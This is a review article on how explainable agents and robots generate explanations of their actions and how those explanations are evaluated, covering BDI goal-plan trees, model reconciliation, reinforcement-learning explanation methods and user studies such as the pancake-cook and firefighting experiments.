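# How explanations from autonomous agents and robots are designed and evaluated

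## What is an explainable agent, and what counts as testing its explanations?

An explainable agent is a robot or program that pursues goals and tells someone the reasons for its actions. Research on such agents is a branch of explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make the behaviour or output of AI systems understandable to people. The agents studied include household robots, self-driving vehicles, characters in computer games, and planning and scheduling software. Researchers work on getting these systems to produce explanations and on finding out whether the explanations help anyone.

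Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe a typical case in which someone asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may wonder what the robot is doing, how a drink from the pantry will be cold, and why the robot didn't open the refrigerator. It can answer the first two questions by saying it is fetching a drink from the pantry and will add ice. The "why" has at least two decent answers, a cause (the user's younger brother drank the cold one this morning) and a purpose (the user can have a cold drink when heading out later). Sakai and Nagai expect people to distrust a robot that cannot answer such questions. They also point out that a robot explaining everything it did would tell the user far more than anyone could take in.

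Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) called this ability "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. Their examples include a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, and a commander whose military robot has dropped a high-priority goal for another. They were thinking mainly of an agent that receives instructions, works more or less alone, and answers questions afterwards, as a soldier does in a debriefing. Such an agent should be able to do four things. It should explain how it chose its plan, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It should report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants. It should say how it adapted when events departed from the plan, and even what it would have done in other circumstances. And it should put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people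 find familiar. Doing so requires a detailed memory of the options the agent weighed and its reasons for choosing among them, which many agents do not keep. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that could do all four.

The aim has changed little since then. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which covers programs that plan and schedule under policies, describes the goal as a concise summary of the logical reasons for an action. Such a summary could reassure users that the agent is working sensibly, or show them what to change if it is not.

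Most XAI research explains single outputs of a trained model rather than the behavior of agents. For example, if a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) diagnoses influenza, the explanation might point to the patient's joint pain. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, call this data-driven XAI because it traces a decision back to the input data. They call the explanation of agents goal-driven XAI, and they have in mind lay users, who tend to credit a robot with beliefs and intentions whether or not it explains itself.

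Explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier or recommender largely because an agent's actions unfold over time. Going to the pantry makes sense as a way to get a cold drink only because a later step adds ice, so an explanation of that movement has to mention the rest of the plan. Langley and colleagues judged it far harder to explain a long stretch of activity afterwards than to explain individual choices as they arise, which is all a film recommender has to do. Sakai and Nagai add that the user of a classifier already knows what the system is trying to do. With a robot, users often need to ask what it is doing, because its body and background knowledge differ from theirs. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) argues that robots also have more behaviour to explain than purely digital systems, partly because they act physically on their surroundings.

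Whether a system learns does not determine whether it counts as an explainable agent. Anjomshoae and colleagues include reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, as long as they pursue goals. Their actions can be hard to explain, though. Sakai and Nagai observe that an agent with a learned policy and no model of its environment can say only that its action should maximise its total reward, which won't help the person waiting for a drink. The boundary is also not entirely clear, since a robot may contain classifiers, for example to recognise objects, and someone may ask about those too.

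### Generation, communication and reception

Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues (2018), in *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance*, divide explanation into three phases, and Anjomshoae and colleagues adopt the same division. In the generation phase, the agent works out a justification, for instance by picking the goal and beliefs that led to an action. Communication covers what the agent passes on and how it presents it. Reception is how the person interprets the explanation. For the robot with the drink, generation means retrieving the fact that the refrigerator holds no cold drink. Communication means conveying this with a short sentence, a picture or a flashing light, and reception succeeds if the user understands the reason for the trip to the pantry. Anjomshoae and colleagues add a loop from reception back to generation, because one answer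 often isn't enough.

Researchers can test something different at each phase. In the generation phase, they can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that actually produced the action. They can also count the reasons it contains, or change the input slightly and see whether the explanation stays stable. None of these tests needs users. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that users can't help assess faithfulness, because an explanation may be well phrased and convincing without giving the robot's real reasons.

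In the communication phase, the things to test are an explanation's wording, level of detail, format and timing. Researchers can go through a checklist themselves, give users a questionnaire, or compare the agent's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same action. Timing gets less attention with classifiers, where an "explain" button may be enough, but someone busy with their own part of a task shared with an agent may never press it. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest having people think aloud while they work with the robot or watch a recording of the session, to find out when they need an explanation.

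Researchers have the most options when they measure reception. They can ask people how much they trust the robot, time how quickly a person and a robot finish a job together, or describe a new situation and ask what the robot would do. Langley and colleagues had already proposed combining ratings of clarity and trust with a measure of how well people can predict the agent's later behaviour.

*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) divides XAI in general more finely, placing abstraction (the causes the system has selected, before anyone decides how to display them) and format between generation and communication. This division helps locate a gap that Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein noticed while reading 1,012 papers on recommender systems for *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*. Papers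 that propose a new method mostly test generation and abstraction, while papers from human-computer interaction mostly test format and communication, often with simulated explanations that no program produced. Hardly anyone tests one method all the way through. Recommender systems are not agents in the sense used here, but the same thing could easily happen with robots. One group could show that its robot extracts the right reasons, and another that people like a certain style of explanation, without anyone knowing whether people would like what the robot extracts.

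### Behaviour that needs no explanation

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by behaving in a way that people understand. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) clarifies the terms for such behaviour, which research groups had used in conflicting ways. Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what an observer would expect, given a known goal. It is *predictable* if the observer can tell from its start how it will continue. It is *legible* if it shows which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing.

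An agent that crosses a grid of cells and cannot go backwards illustrates the terms. If it might be heading for any of three places, a legible route makes clear early which one it is, while an illegible route keeps all three likely for some time. If there is only one goal, the explicable route goes straight there. A detour is inexplicable to the observer even when the robot has a good reason for it, such as an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall. When several routes are equally short, each is explicable, but a route is predictable only if its first step leaves a single way to go on.

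*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes legibility as choosing the opening stretch of behaviour τ that maximises P(g | τ), the probability that a human observer assigns to the agent's real goal g after seeing τ. It measures explicability by the distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan the human would have expected, so a plan can be more or less explicable.

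A robot cannot always behave in ways people find easy to understand. Sakai and Nagai note that robots and people have different bodies and abilities, so a robot cannot always plan as a person would. People may also expect a robot fetching a drink to go to the refrigerator, but this won't help if the refrigerator is empty. How much a robot should rely on predictable behaviour rather than explanation depends on the situation. Predictable behaviour is valuable to a rescue team that may have no time to listen to explanations, whereas a household robot usually has time to talk.

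Anjomshoae and colleagues define an explanation as a communicative action that an agent performs to increase someone's knowledge of the agent. The action can be a sentence, an image on a screen or a coloured light, but movement that merely happens to match expectations doesn't count. The rule is sensible but hard to apply strictly, because a robot can also move in a particular way to inform people, and their review includes a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues of how robot motion affects collaboration.

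### Kinds of test

Papers on explainable agents differ widely in how they support their explanations. Some contain no evaluation. Others print a few of the system's explanations and leave readers to judge whether they look sensible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of more than 300 papers on explainable AI methods, calls this "anecdotal evidence". Such examples show that a system runs and give an idea of its output, but the researchers may well have picked the good ones. A computational evaluation measures properties of the explanations, such as length or accuracy, without involving people. In a user study, people receive explanations, and researchers record their answers, ratings or performance.

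User studies should not be ranked above the other kinds of evaluation, because a computational evaluation can address faithfulness, which a user study cannot. User studies also vary, from a few survey questions to weeks of work with a real machine.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations in a way that captures some of this range. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using a system designed to help with diagnosis, and the researcher checks whether the explanations helped, say by exposing errors. A shortened version of the task with the same experts still qualifies. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to use a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

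*Human-grounded* evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one, called a proxy task, and often uses lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts such as doctors. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Doshi-Velez and Kim were writing about machine learning in general, where the output is usually a label. For an agent, the natural counterpart is its next action.

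*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal measure of quality, such as how few factors an explanation mentions, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the kind of model or measure in question. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The validation condition matters most, because unless someone has checked that people understand shorter explanations better, a method's ability to shorten explanations is not evidence that it helps people understand them. The same concern applies one level up, where a proxy task is informative only to the extent that it keeps what makes the real task hard.

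*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) used a simplified task to study explanations from robots that reason with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Participants looked at a still image of a robot in a kitchen and read six short descriptions of household tasks, each with an action likely to surprise them. They said whether they would like an explanation and rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. This is a reasonable way to learn what people think they would want to hear, but participants did not see the robot move or have to work around it.

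Studies also differ in realism in ways that Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories do not capture. The task, system, participants, setting and consequences can each be close to intended use or far from it. For example, a study might recruit the intended users, such as firefighters, but have them direct a simulated robot, or it might use a real robot but test it with students in a laboratory.

### Two reviews and their rules

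Two systematic reviews have counted how researchers build and test explainable agents, and their selection rules affect what the counts mean.

Anjomshoae and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, the ACM's library and Google Scholar with combinations of terms such as "explainable AI", "agent", "robot" and "transparency". They collected 303 papers, checked the abstracts and texts, and kept the 62 that met seven criteria. Each paper had to date from 2008 to 2018, be relevant to XAI, make an original contribution (a model or an architecture was enough), be accessible, concern goal-driven agents, not duplicate a fuller version, and involve an explicit communicative action. They graded the papers for quality only after selecting them, so weak papers stayed in.

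In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) covered only physical or simulated robots. Their searches of five databases returned 803 results. Filtering by date (2015 or later), language, publication type and subject area left 129, to which they added eight papers they had picked beforehand as a reference set. They then removed duplicates and screened the abstracts, followed by the full texts, which left 29 papers. They required papers to implement a way of generating explanations and excluded reviews and purely theoretical work, but initially exempted the reference set.

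They then scored each paper on ten questions, with one point for yes and half a point for partly, and kept the 22 papers that scored at least 7. One question was whether the paper runs an experiment to evaluate its method, and another was whether it sets out any way of evaluating its explanations. Two more concerned the data and the rigour of the analysis. A paper with no experiment, data or evaluation would lose four points and fail. The scoring therefore favoured papers that include testing, and the share of the 22 with evaluations is probably higher than in robotics research at large.

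The two reviews selected papers differently. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, by Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, is among the 62 papers in the earlier review. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues also had it in their reference set, but scored it 3.5 and excluded it. The final samples share only one paper, a 2018 study by Gong and Zhang of robots that signal their intentions, so neither review simply repeats the other's material. The earlier review is now dated because it stops in 2018, whereas the later one includes a 2023 system that uses large language models to interpret a robot's logs.

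## How do agents produce explanations, and in which applications?

In the papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed in 2019, the most common applications were collaborative tasks (29%), in which a robot works with people, for example in a factory or a military team. Robot navigation made up 20%, games 17%, search and rescue 10%, and training 9%. Recommender systems, health care and ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings) made up 5% each. In games, computer-controlled characters explain themselves to make players less frustrated. A virtual firefighter helps train crisis managers, and a health assistant helps children cope with type 1 diabetes. The recommender systems, which suggest films and music, are an odd fit for a review of goal-driven agents.

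What needs explaining depends on the application. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes navigating robots that explain why they took one route rather than another, or which obstacles they detected. When software manages a complex installation, explanations help a human operator find a fault and step in quickly. When several agents work together, someone may want to know how their separate choices produced behaviour that nobody programmed.

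In the later review of robots by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, 12 of the 22 papers concern social robots, a category that includes household robots. Industrial and service robots have three papers each (one paper counts under both), one paper covers space rovers, and four have no particular application. Navigation comes up in 16 of the 22. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier review's 20%, because Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues count navigation as a skill rather than an application, so a social robot that drives to the kitchen falls under both "social" and "navigation". They think navigation is popular because so many tasks require it and because it raises obvious questions, such as why a robot changed its route. It probably also helps that a map makes the alternatives easy to see.

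The reviews are less informative about how the agents were built. Of the 62 papers in the 2019 review, about two thirds either name no architecture or platform for generating explanations (22 papers) or use a custom-built one (18). Nine use a BDI agent, which is programmed in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The other 13 use five different architectures, each found in at most three papers. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, who looked specifically for methods, sorted them into six loose groups and noted that several papers fit none of them.

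Methods for producing explanations differ mainly because agents store different kinds of information. Sado and colleagues distinguish deliberative agents, which plan with an explicit model of the world, from reactive ones, which respond to each situation without such a model. A deliberative agent already has goals and beliefs that it can report, while a reactive one may have only numbers.

### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

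BDI agents are the easiest to explain because their programs already contain the concepts that people use to explain each other's behavior. Sado and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the agent logs its beliefs, goals and actions, and an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals behind an action when someone asks about it. Harbers and colleagues built early versions for virtual training, using fixed patterns to select the reasons. In such training, an agent that reveals its actual beliefs can show trainees that they have misjudged what others know or want.

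*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a more general algorithm, which Winikoff and three colleagues first published in 2021. It uses a goal-plan tree, which shows the agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each goal, and the actions each way involves. Some goals require everything below them in the tree, often in a set order. Others require only one of the options below them, so the agent has to choose.

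Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. The shop sells good but expensive coffee. In this case, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?"

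To answer, the algorithm starts at that action and works its way up the tree, collecting three kinds of reason.

The algorithm begins with desires, the goals above the action. Three goals are above getting the card: get a staff card, get kitchen coffee, and get coffee. The algorithm drops any goal that can be achieved through any one of several options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, "I want kitchen coffee" implies "I want coffee". This leaves only the goal of getting kitchen coffee.

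Beliefs come next, and they have three sources. The first is the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except those that the agent's own earlier steps brought about. For example, someone who walked to the shop to buy coffee need not mention being there. The second is any condition attached to the action or to the goals above it. The third is the conditions that ruled out other options, which here means Ann's absence.

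Finally, the algorithm looks at the options that were open but not taken, and infers that the agent preferred what it did. Winikoff calls these preferences "valuings". The full explanation has six reasons:

- The agent wanted to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred getting its own card to getting a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

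The agent's money affects the explanation even though it is not on the list. Because the agent could afford the shop, the shop appears as a rejected option. If the agent had had no money, the last reason would have been a belief ("I had no money") instead of a preference. The tree can also specify that the agent tries its options in a fixed order. The algorithm then reports only why the earlier options failed and infers no preferences.

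The algorithm gives six reasons for fetching a card, which is a lot for such a simple action. A contrastive version gives only two when the question is why the agent didn't get a colleague's card instead.

This method requires a programmer to write the tree, with names and conditions that make sense to other people, and the agent to remember which conditions held at each choice. The quality of the reasons depends on the tree. The basic algorithm reports that the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop, but not that the shop is expensive, though a programmer can add such information. It also outputs symbols rather than sentences, so for a study with a pancake-making robot and search-and-rescue drones, Winikoff put the software's explanations into English by hand. In one of them, a drone hands over supplies partly because it has a task to guide the first responder, although the request was for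 a delivery. This mistake, which could be in the tree or the wording, would confuse a user.

For an agent that has no goal-plan tree to supply reasons, Winikoff suggests building a graph from its observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to the agent, as another group did in 2024 for plain "why" questions. The reasons would then be an interpretation of the behaviour rather than a record of how the agent chose.

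### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A goal-plan tree gives everyone the same full explanation, including people who already know most of it. Model reconciliation, a method from research on automated planning, starts instead from what the user has got wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for people and robots that work together.

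A robot's planner works from a model of the task, consisting of the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The user also has a model of the task, and if it differs from the robot's, a plan that is optimal in the robot's model may look wasteful to the user. Chakraborti and colleagues define an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan look better, and ideally optimal.

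Their example is a Fetch robot (a wheeled machine with one arm) that has to carry a block to another place. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. A user who thinks that the robot can simply drive off sees no point in the second step. The two models differ in three ways:

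- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot needs to mention only the first. Once the user knows that moving requires a tucked arm, no shorter plan is left.

Let π\* be the robot's plan and M the user's model after the corrections. C(π\*, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C\*(M) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in the same model. An explanation is complete if C(π\*, M) = C\*(M). On this view, the best explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections.

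To find an explanation, a search program starts with the user's model, changes one item to match the robot's model, and computes the best plan for the result. If that plan is still better than the robot's, the program tries other sets of corrections, smallest first. This can take a long time, since n differences between the models allow 2ⁿ sets of corrections and each set may require a new round of planning. The robot can avoid the search by listing every difference, but the list may be very long. It can instead list only the differences that concern actions in its plan. This list is usually shorter, but if it leaves out a misconception about some other action, a different plan may still look better to the user.

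The smallest explanation can also stop working later. Suppose the user of the Fetch robot finds out that moving requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. The robot's plan then looks as if it would fail, because nothing in it seems to lower the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it like this. A monotonic explanation is often longer, and here the robot would have to add that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

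The more serious difficulty is that the robot needs the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has it, that it is in the same planning language as the robot's own model, and that the user can find the optimal plan as well as the planner can. They acknowledge that in practice a robot would have to learn the user's model. These assumptions are not very realistic for someone who has just met a robot.

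Researchers have since tried to relax these assumptions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites a 2018 method that finds corrections suitable for several possible user models at once. It also questions requiring optimal plans, because people accept many plans that are merely good, and because no algorithm can always find the optimal plan for hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces the known user model with a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation and uses the person's response to revise its model of their beliefs. This is closer to how people explain things, but the method still represents the person's beliefs as a logic program.

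Another method explains plans without a model of the user. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* applies it to a program that schedules nurses under 20 rules, most of them about individual preferences. Breaking a rule adds penalty points, and the program looks for the schedule with the fewest. To explain a decision, the program forces the opposite one, runs again, and records which rules the new schedule breaks. For example, to explain why a nurse called Zelda has a certain Saturday off, it forbids that day off. The new schedule breaks the rule that Zelda's days off start on a Saturday, so the program gives that rule as the reason.

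This works well when one rule settles the matter. It works less well for Howard, a nurse without preferences, whom the program had not put on the day shift on a certain date. When he is forced onto that shift, the program has to search through everyone else's preferences, which it can't finish in reasonable time. It stops after a time limit and uses the latest schedule it has found, in which a nurse called Yanni works a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. The program then explains that all possible schedules would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish. It includes a note at the end that other schedules might break different rules, but not that one might break none. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's.

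### Explaining an agent that learned by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent may have neither a goal-plan tree nor a model of the task. What many such agents do have is a Q-value for every action in every situation. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. The Q-value of action a in situation s is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it:

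Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A trained agent typically picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Q-values make poor explanations. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) imagine a robot telling its user that it went left because the Q-value for left was -0.181. They would prefer it to say that going left gives it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. They tested three ways to estimate this probability, on two simulated navigation tasks and a task in which a robot sorts objects it sees through a camera.

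The first method is to count how often each action led to success. During training, the robot stores every action it takes and the situation in which it took it. It then estimates an action's chance of success by dividing the number of times the action was part of a successful run by the total number of times it took that action. This uses the robot's real experience, but the record takes up a lot of memory and becomes unmanageable when situations vary continuously, as camera images do. The count also includes mistakes from early in training, so it may understate how well the trained robot would do.

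In the second method, the robot learns the chance of success alongside the Q-values, in an extra table or neural network. The third needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-values into a chance of success with a logarithmic formula. Cruz and colleagues used the counts as a baseline and found that the other two methods, which use fewer resources, gave estimates close to it.

The formula-based figure can still mislead users. Suppose that the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal and that γ is 0.9. An action that is certain to lead to the goal ten steps later has a Q-value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An action with a 35% chance of reaching the goal at once and no chance afterwards has about the same Q-value. A formula that uses only Q-values cannot distinguish these two cases, and a user who hears "35%" will think of the second. The formula also had problems with negative and very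 small Q-values. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) added a step that rescales such values before the formula is applied, and also used the method on a simulated robot task with no natural end.

The sentences in Cruz and colleagues' paper are examples of what a robot might say, not automatically generated explanations. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) then turned the estimates into explanations and showed them to people without technical training.

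#### Expected rewards

An agent can also explain an action by the reward it expects from it. Most reward functions combine several aims, and reward decomposition keeps these separate, so each action has one Q-value per aim. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for being on time and loses points for risking a collision. Turning left scores 10 for punctuality and -3 for risk, a total of 7. Turning right scores 6 and -1, a total of 5. The totals show only that left is better, but with the separate values the robot can explain that it turned left because the time saved outweighs the extra risk.

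*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the Q-value by time step as well as by aim, which shows when the agent expects each reward. For example, two routes may have the same total, but one carries a risk of collision right away and the other only near the end, a difference a passenger might want to know about.

Agents can report the situations they expect instead of the rewards they expect, for example by predicting a labelled picture of what the camera will show next. Of the methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that explain an action by its expected outcome, 16 describe future situations and 10 describe future rewards.

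Reward decomposition works only if the reward has parts that mean something to people. A game that gives the agent one point for winning and nothing otherwise has no parts to separate. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining learned controllers, uses a language model to separate the parts. The model receives the reward function's code and a short description of the controlled system, then writes new code that returns each part of the reward with a short name. It is easy to check that the parts add up to the original reward, but harder to check that the names shown to the user describe them well.

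#### Saliency maps and clips

Saliency maps are pictures that show which parts of an image influenced an agent's choice. One way to make them is to blur each small patch of the image in turn, measure how much the agent's output changes, and highlight the patches that made the most difference. Researchers often use them for agents that play video games from the screen. Making them requires access to the agent's network but no information about its goals or rewards. Cruz and colleagues point out that explanations based on features of the situation don't show how an action will help the agent reach its goal. For example, a saliency map can show that an enemy influenced the agent's choice, but not whether the agent meant to attack it or run away.

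Selected clips give people a general idea of how an agent behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, looks for situations in which the choice of action matters a lot, as measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value. When the gap is large, for example because one action is fine and another disastrous, the method saves the moments around that situation as a clip. Anjomshoae and colleagues list HIGHLIGHTS among explanations that help people decide how much autonomy to grant an agent. However, the clips don't include the agent's reasons, so viewers have to guess why it acted as it did. If the agent's Q-values are wrong, the method may also pick unimportant scenes and miss the dangerous ones.

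### Logs, behaviour trees and knowledge bases

Many robots combine a planner, several learned components and a lot of ordinary code, so no single model covers everything they do. Researchers often explain these robots' behavior using whatever records the software already keeps.

Logs are the most general of these. Two of the 22 papers that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed describe systems that explain behaviour from the logs of ROS, a widely used collection of software for building robots. One of these, the 2023 system that uses large language models, is the only one in the review to cover all five skills that the review distinguishes: perception, navigation, manipulation, decision-making and interaction. This breadth makes sense because any part of a robot can write to a log. But a log contains only what programmers chose to record. It may show that a robot stopped without showing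 why, and a language model can fill that gap with a plausible guess.

Behaviour trees have more structure. A behaviour tree is a control program that breaks a task down into steps and specifies what to do when a step fails. A robot's current step can be explained by its position in the tree. The task above it gives its purpose, the steps below it show how the robot will carry it out, and a failed step nearby may explain why the robot has changed what it is doing. Explanations drawn from goal-plan trees work in a similar way and have similar drawbacks. Programmers write behaviour trees to control robots, so some steps will mean nothing to a user, and the tree doesn't record why the programmer chose a particular order.

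Other robots answer questions from a knowledge base, often organised by an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in the robot's world and how they are related. The review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues includes one such system for collaborative robots and two for navigation that combine an ontology with other information, such as events along the route. A robot like this can explain that it went around an object because the object was a person, but only if someone has added people and their relevance to route planning to the knowledge base. Another system in the review replays the robot's past behaviour to help the user understand what happened.

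The newest papers suggest that researchers are adding language models to these methods rather than replacing the methods with them. Winikoff still uses a goal-plan tree, and the nurse scheduler fills in sentence templates. In *TalkToAgent*, the language model writes code, but the explanation is based on the agent's reward function.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a clear example of this combination. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. When it doesn't offer an action, the user can ask why. The idea comes from model reconciliation, but the robot needs no model of the user because it can infer what the user believes from the question. For example, a user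 who asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks that the robot knows about the cup.

A language model first extracts the object and the action from the question. It then makes up to four checks against the robot's records:

1. Is the object in the database of things the robot knows? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know such objects.
2. Is the action in fact available right now? If so, the robot says that it can do it after all.
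3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, it says so.
4. Is the action blocked by an unmet precondition? If so, the robot names the precondition. If the action isn't on the blocked list either, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do that.

The language model is useful here because people and databases use different names. It can infer that "greenish cup" probably means the item stored as "green_mug". The user can also correct the robot's record. If the record lists the microwave as closed and the user replies that it is open, the system updates the record, and actions that require an open microwave become available.

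Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes in a simulated copy of the robot, running each three times. It correctly explained all the cases in which the robot had not located an object, and 79% of those with an unmet precondition. Its suggestions for moving the wheelchair to get a better view were right 78% of the time. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on the records and that the language model can't guess the reasons without them. However, the test was small, and the accuracy figures average the judgments of one of the researchers and the same language model that had produced the answers, although the two rarely disagreed.

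The mistakes often involved names. In an early trial, the model took a green apple as evidence that the robot had located the "greenish mug". The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a small dictionary of such names, accuracy on unmet preconditions rose from 79% to 92%.

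## How much should an explanation say, and does it adapt to the user?

An agent has to choose how much of what it knows to put into an explanation. Researchers call this the explanation's granularity, but the word covers several things, including the number of reasons and their level. A robot that cracks an egg can give a single reason at the level of the next step (it is about to stir), the subgoal (it is making batter) or the overall goal (it is making pancakes). An explanation of any length can also suit the situation or the listener well or badly. "I'm making pancakes" is useful to someone who has just walked into the kitchen, but not to the person who ordered them, who already knows that.

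Anjomshoae and colleagues asked about granularity in their 2019 review but counted adaptation. Of the 62 papers, 43% describe context-aware explanations, in which the agent considers the situation when choosing what to say. Another 10% describe user-aware explanations, which depend on user characteristics such as age or preferences. In 6% the explanations are both, and in 41% they are neither. Overall, about half of the papers adapt explanations to the situation, but only about a sixth adapt them to the person. This may be because a robot already has sensors for its surroundings but has to ask or guess what a person knows.

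These figures describe only how the agents were designed. A paper counts as context-aware if its agent takes the context into account, even if nobody checked that this helped. Almost all the explanations were meant for people, and very few papers had agents explain themselves to other agents. Personalisation made up only 8% of the future challenges that the papers named, so the researchers' plans did not suggest much change.

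### Goals or beliefs

*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared three simple rules for choosing a single reason to explain an agent's action. The agent was a virtual cook making pancakes, and the rules picked reasons from its goal-plan tree. The cook could give the goal directly above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or whatever it was going to do next. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes, ten for each rule, rated the explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness.

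Explaining an action by its goal did slightly better on average, but the best rule depended on the kind of action. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, gives usefulness scores from 1 to 5 for ten of the actions. Where the cook could do several things in any order, the next step scored 3.4 and the goal 3.2. Where the order was fixed, the next step scored only 1.8 and the goal 2.9. Beliefs scored between 2.4 and 2.8 throughout. Harbers and colleagues call the best scores above average because they exceed 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3, so even the best explanations were rated only moderately useful.

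This is probably because one reason wasn't enough. When the same participants saw the cook's goal-plan tree and marked the elements they would mention themselves, they chose 1.7 on average, often a goal together with a belief. Broekens and colleagues concluded that the goal directly above the action is the best default, and that nearly every action needs at least one more element. For a step in a fixed sequence, the additional element is the belief that made the step possible. When the agent has chosen between alternatives, it may also need to mention the condition on the goal above.

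Two related studies of firefighting suggest that whether to explain an action with a goal or a belief depends on what the listener knows. In one, eight instructors from the Dutch navy played through a simulated fire on board a ship and then explained 12 actions of the virtual crew. Their 88 explanations were short, with 62 containing one element and 26 containing two. When asked to choose the explanations from a list that would help trainees most, they mostly chose goals. In the other study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting mostly chose beliefs. For actions that the firefighter took only under certain conditions, they chose beliefs 97% of the time.

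That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the navy instructors saw no conditional actions. The gap is smaller for actions that both studies included. When the order of actions was free, the newcomers chose a belief in 50% of cases and the instructors in 17%. When the order was fixed, the newcomers did so in 34% of cases and the instructors in 28%. Harbers and colleagues suggest that a newcomer can guess a firefighter's goal but not what the firefighter has noticed, and that experts may not realise this. If so, experts are a poor choice for deciding what an agent should tell beginners.

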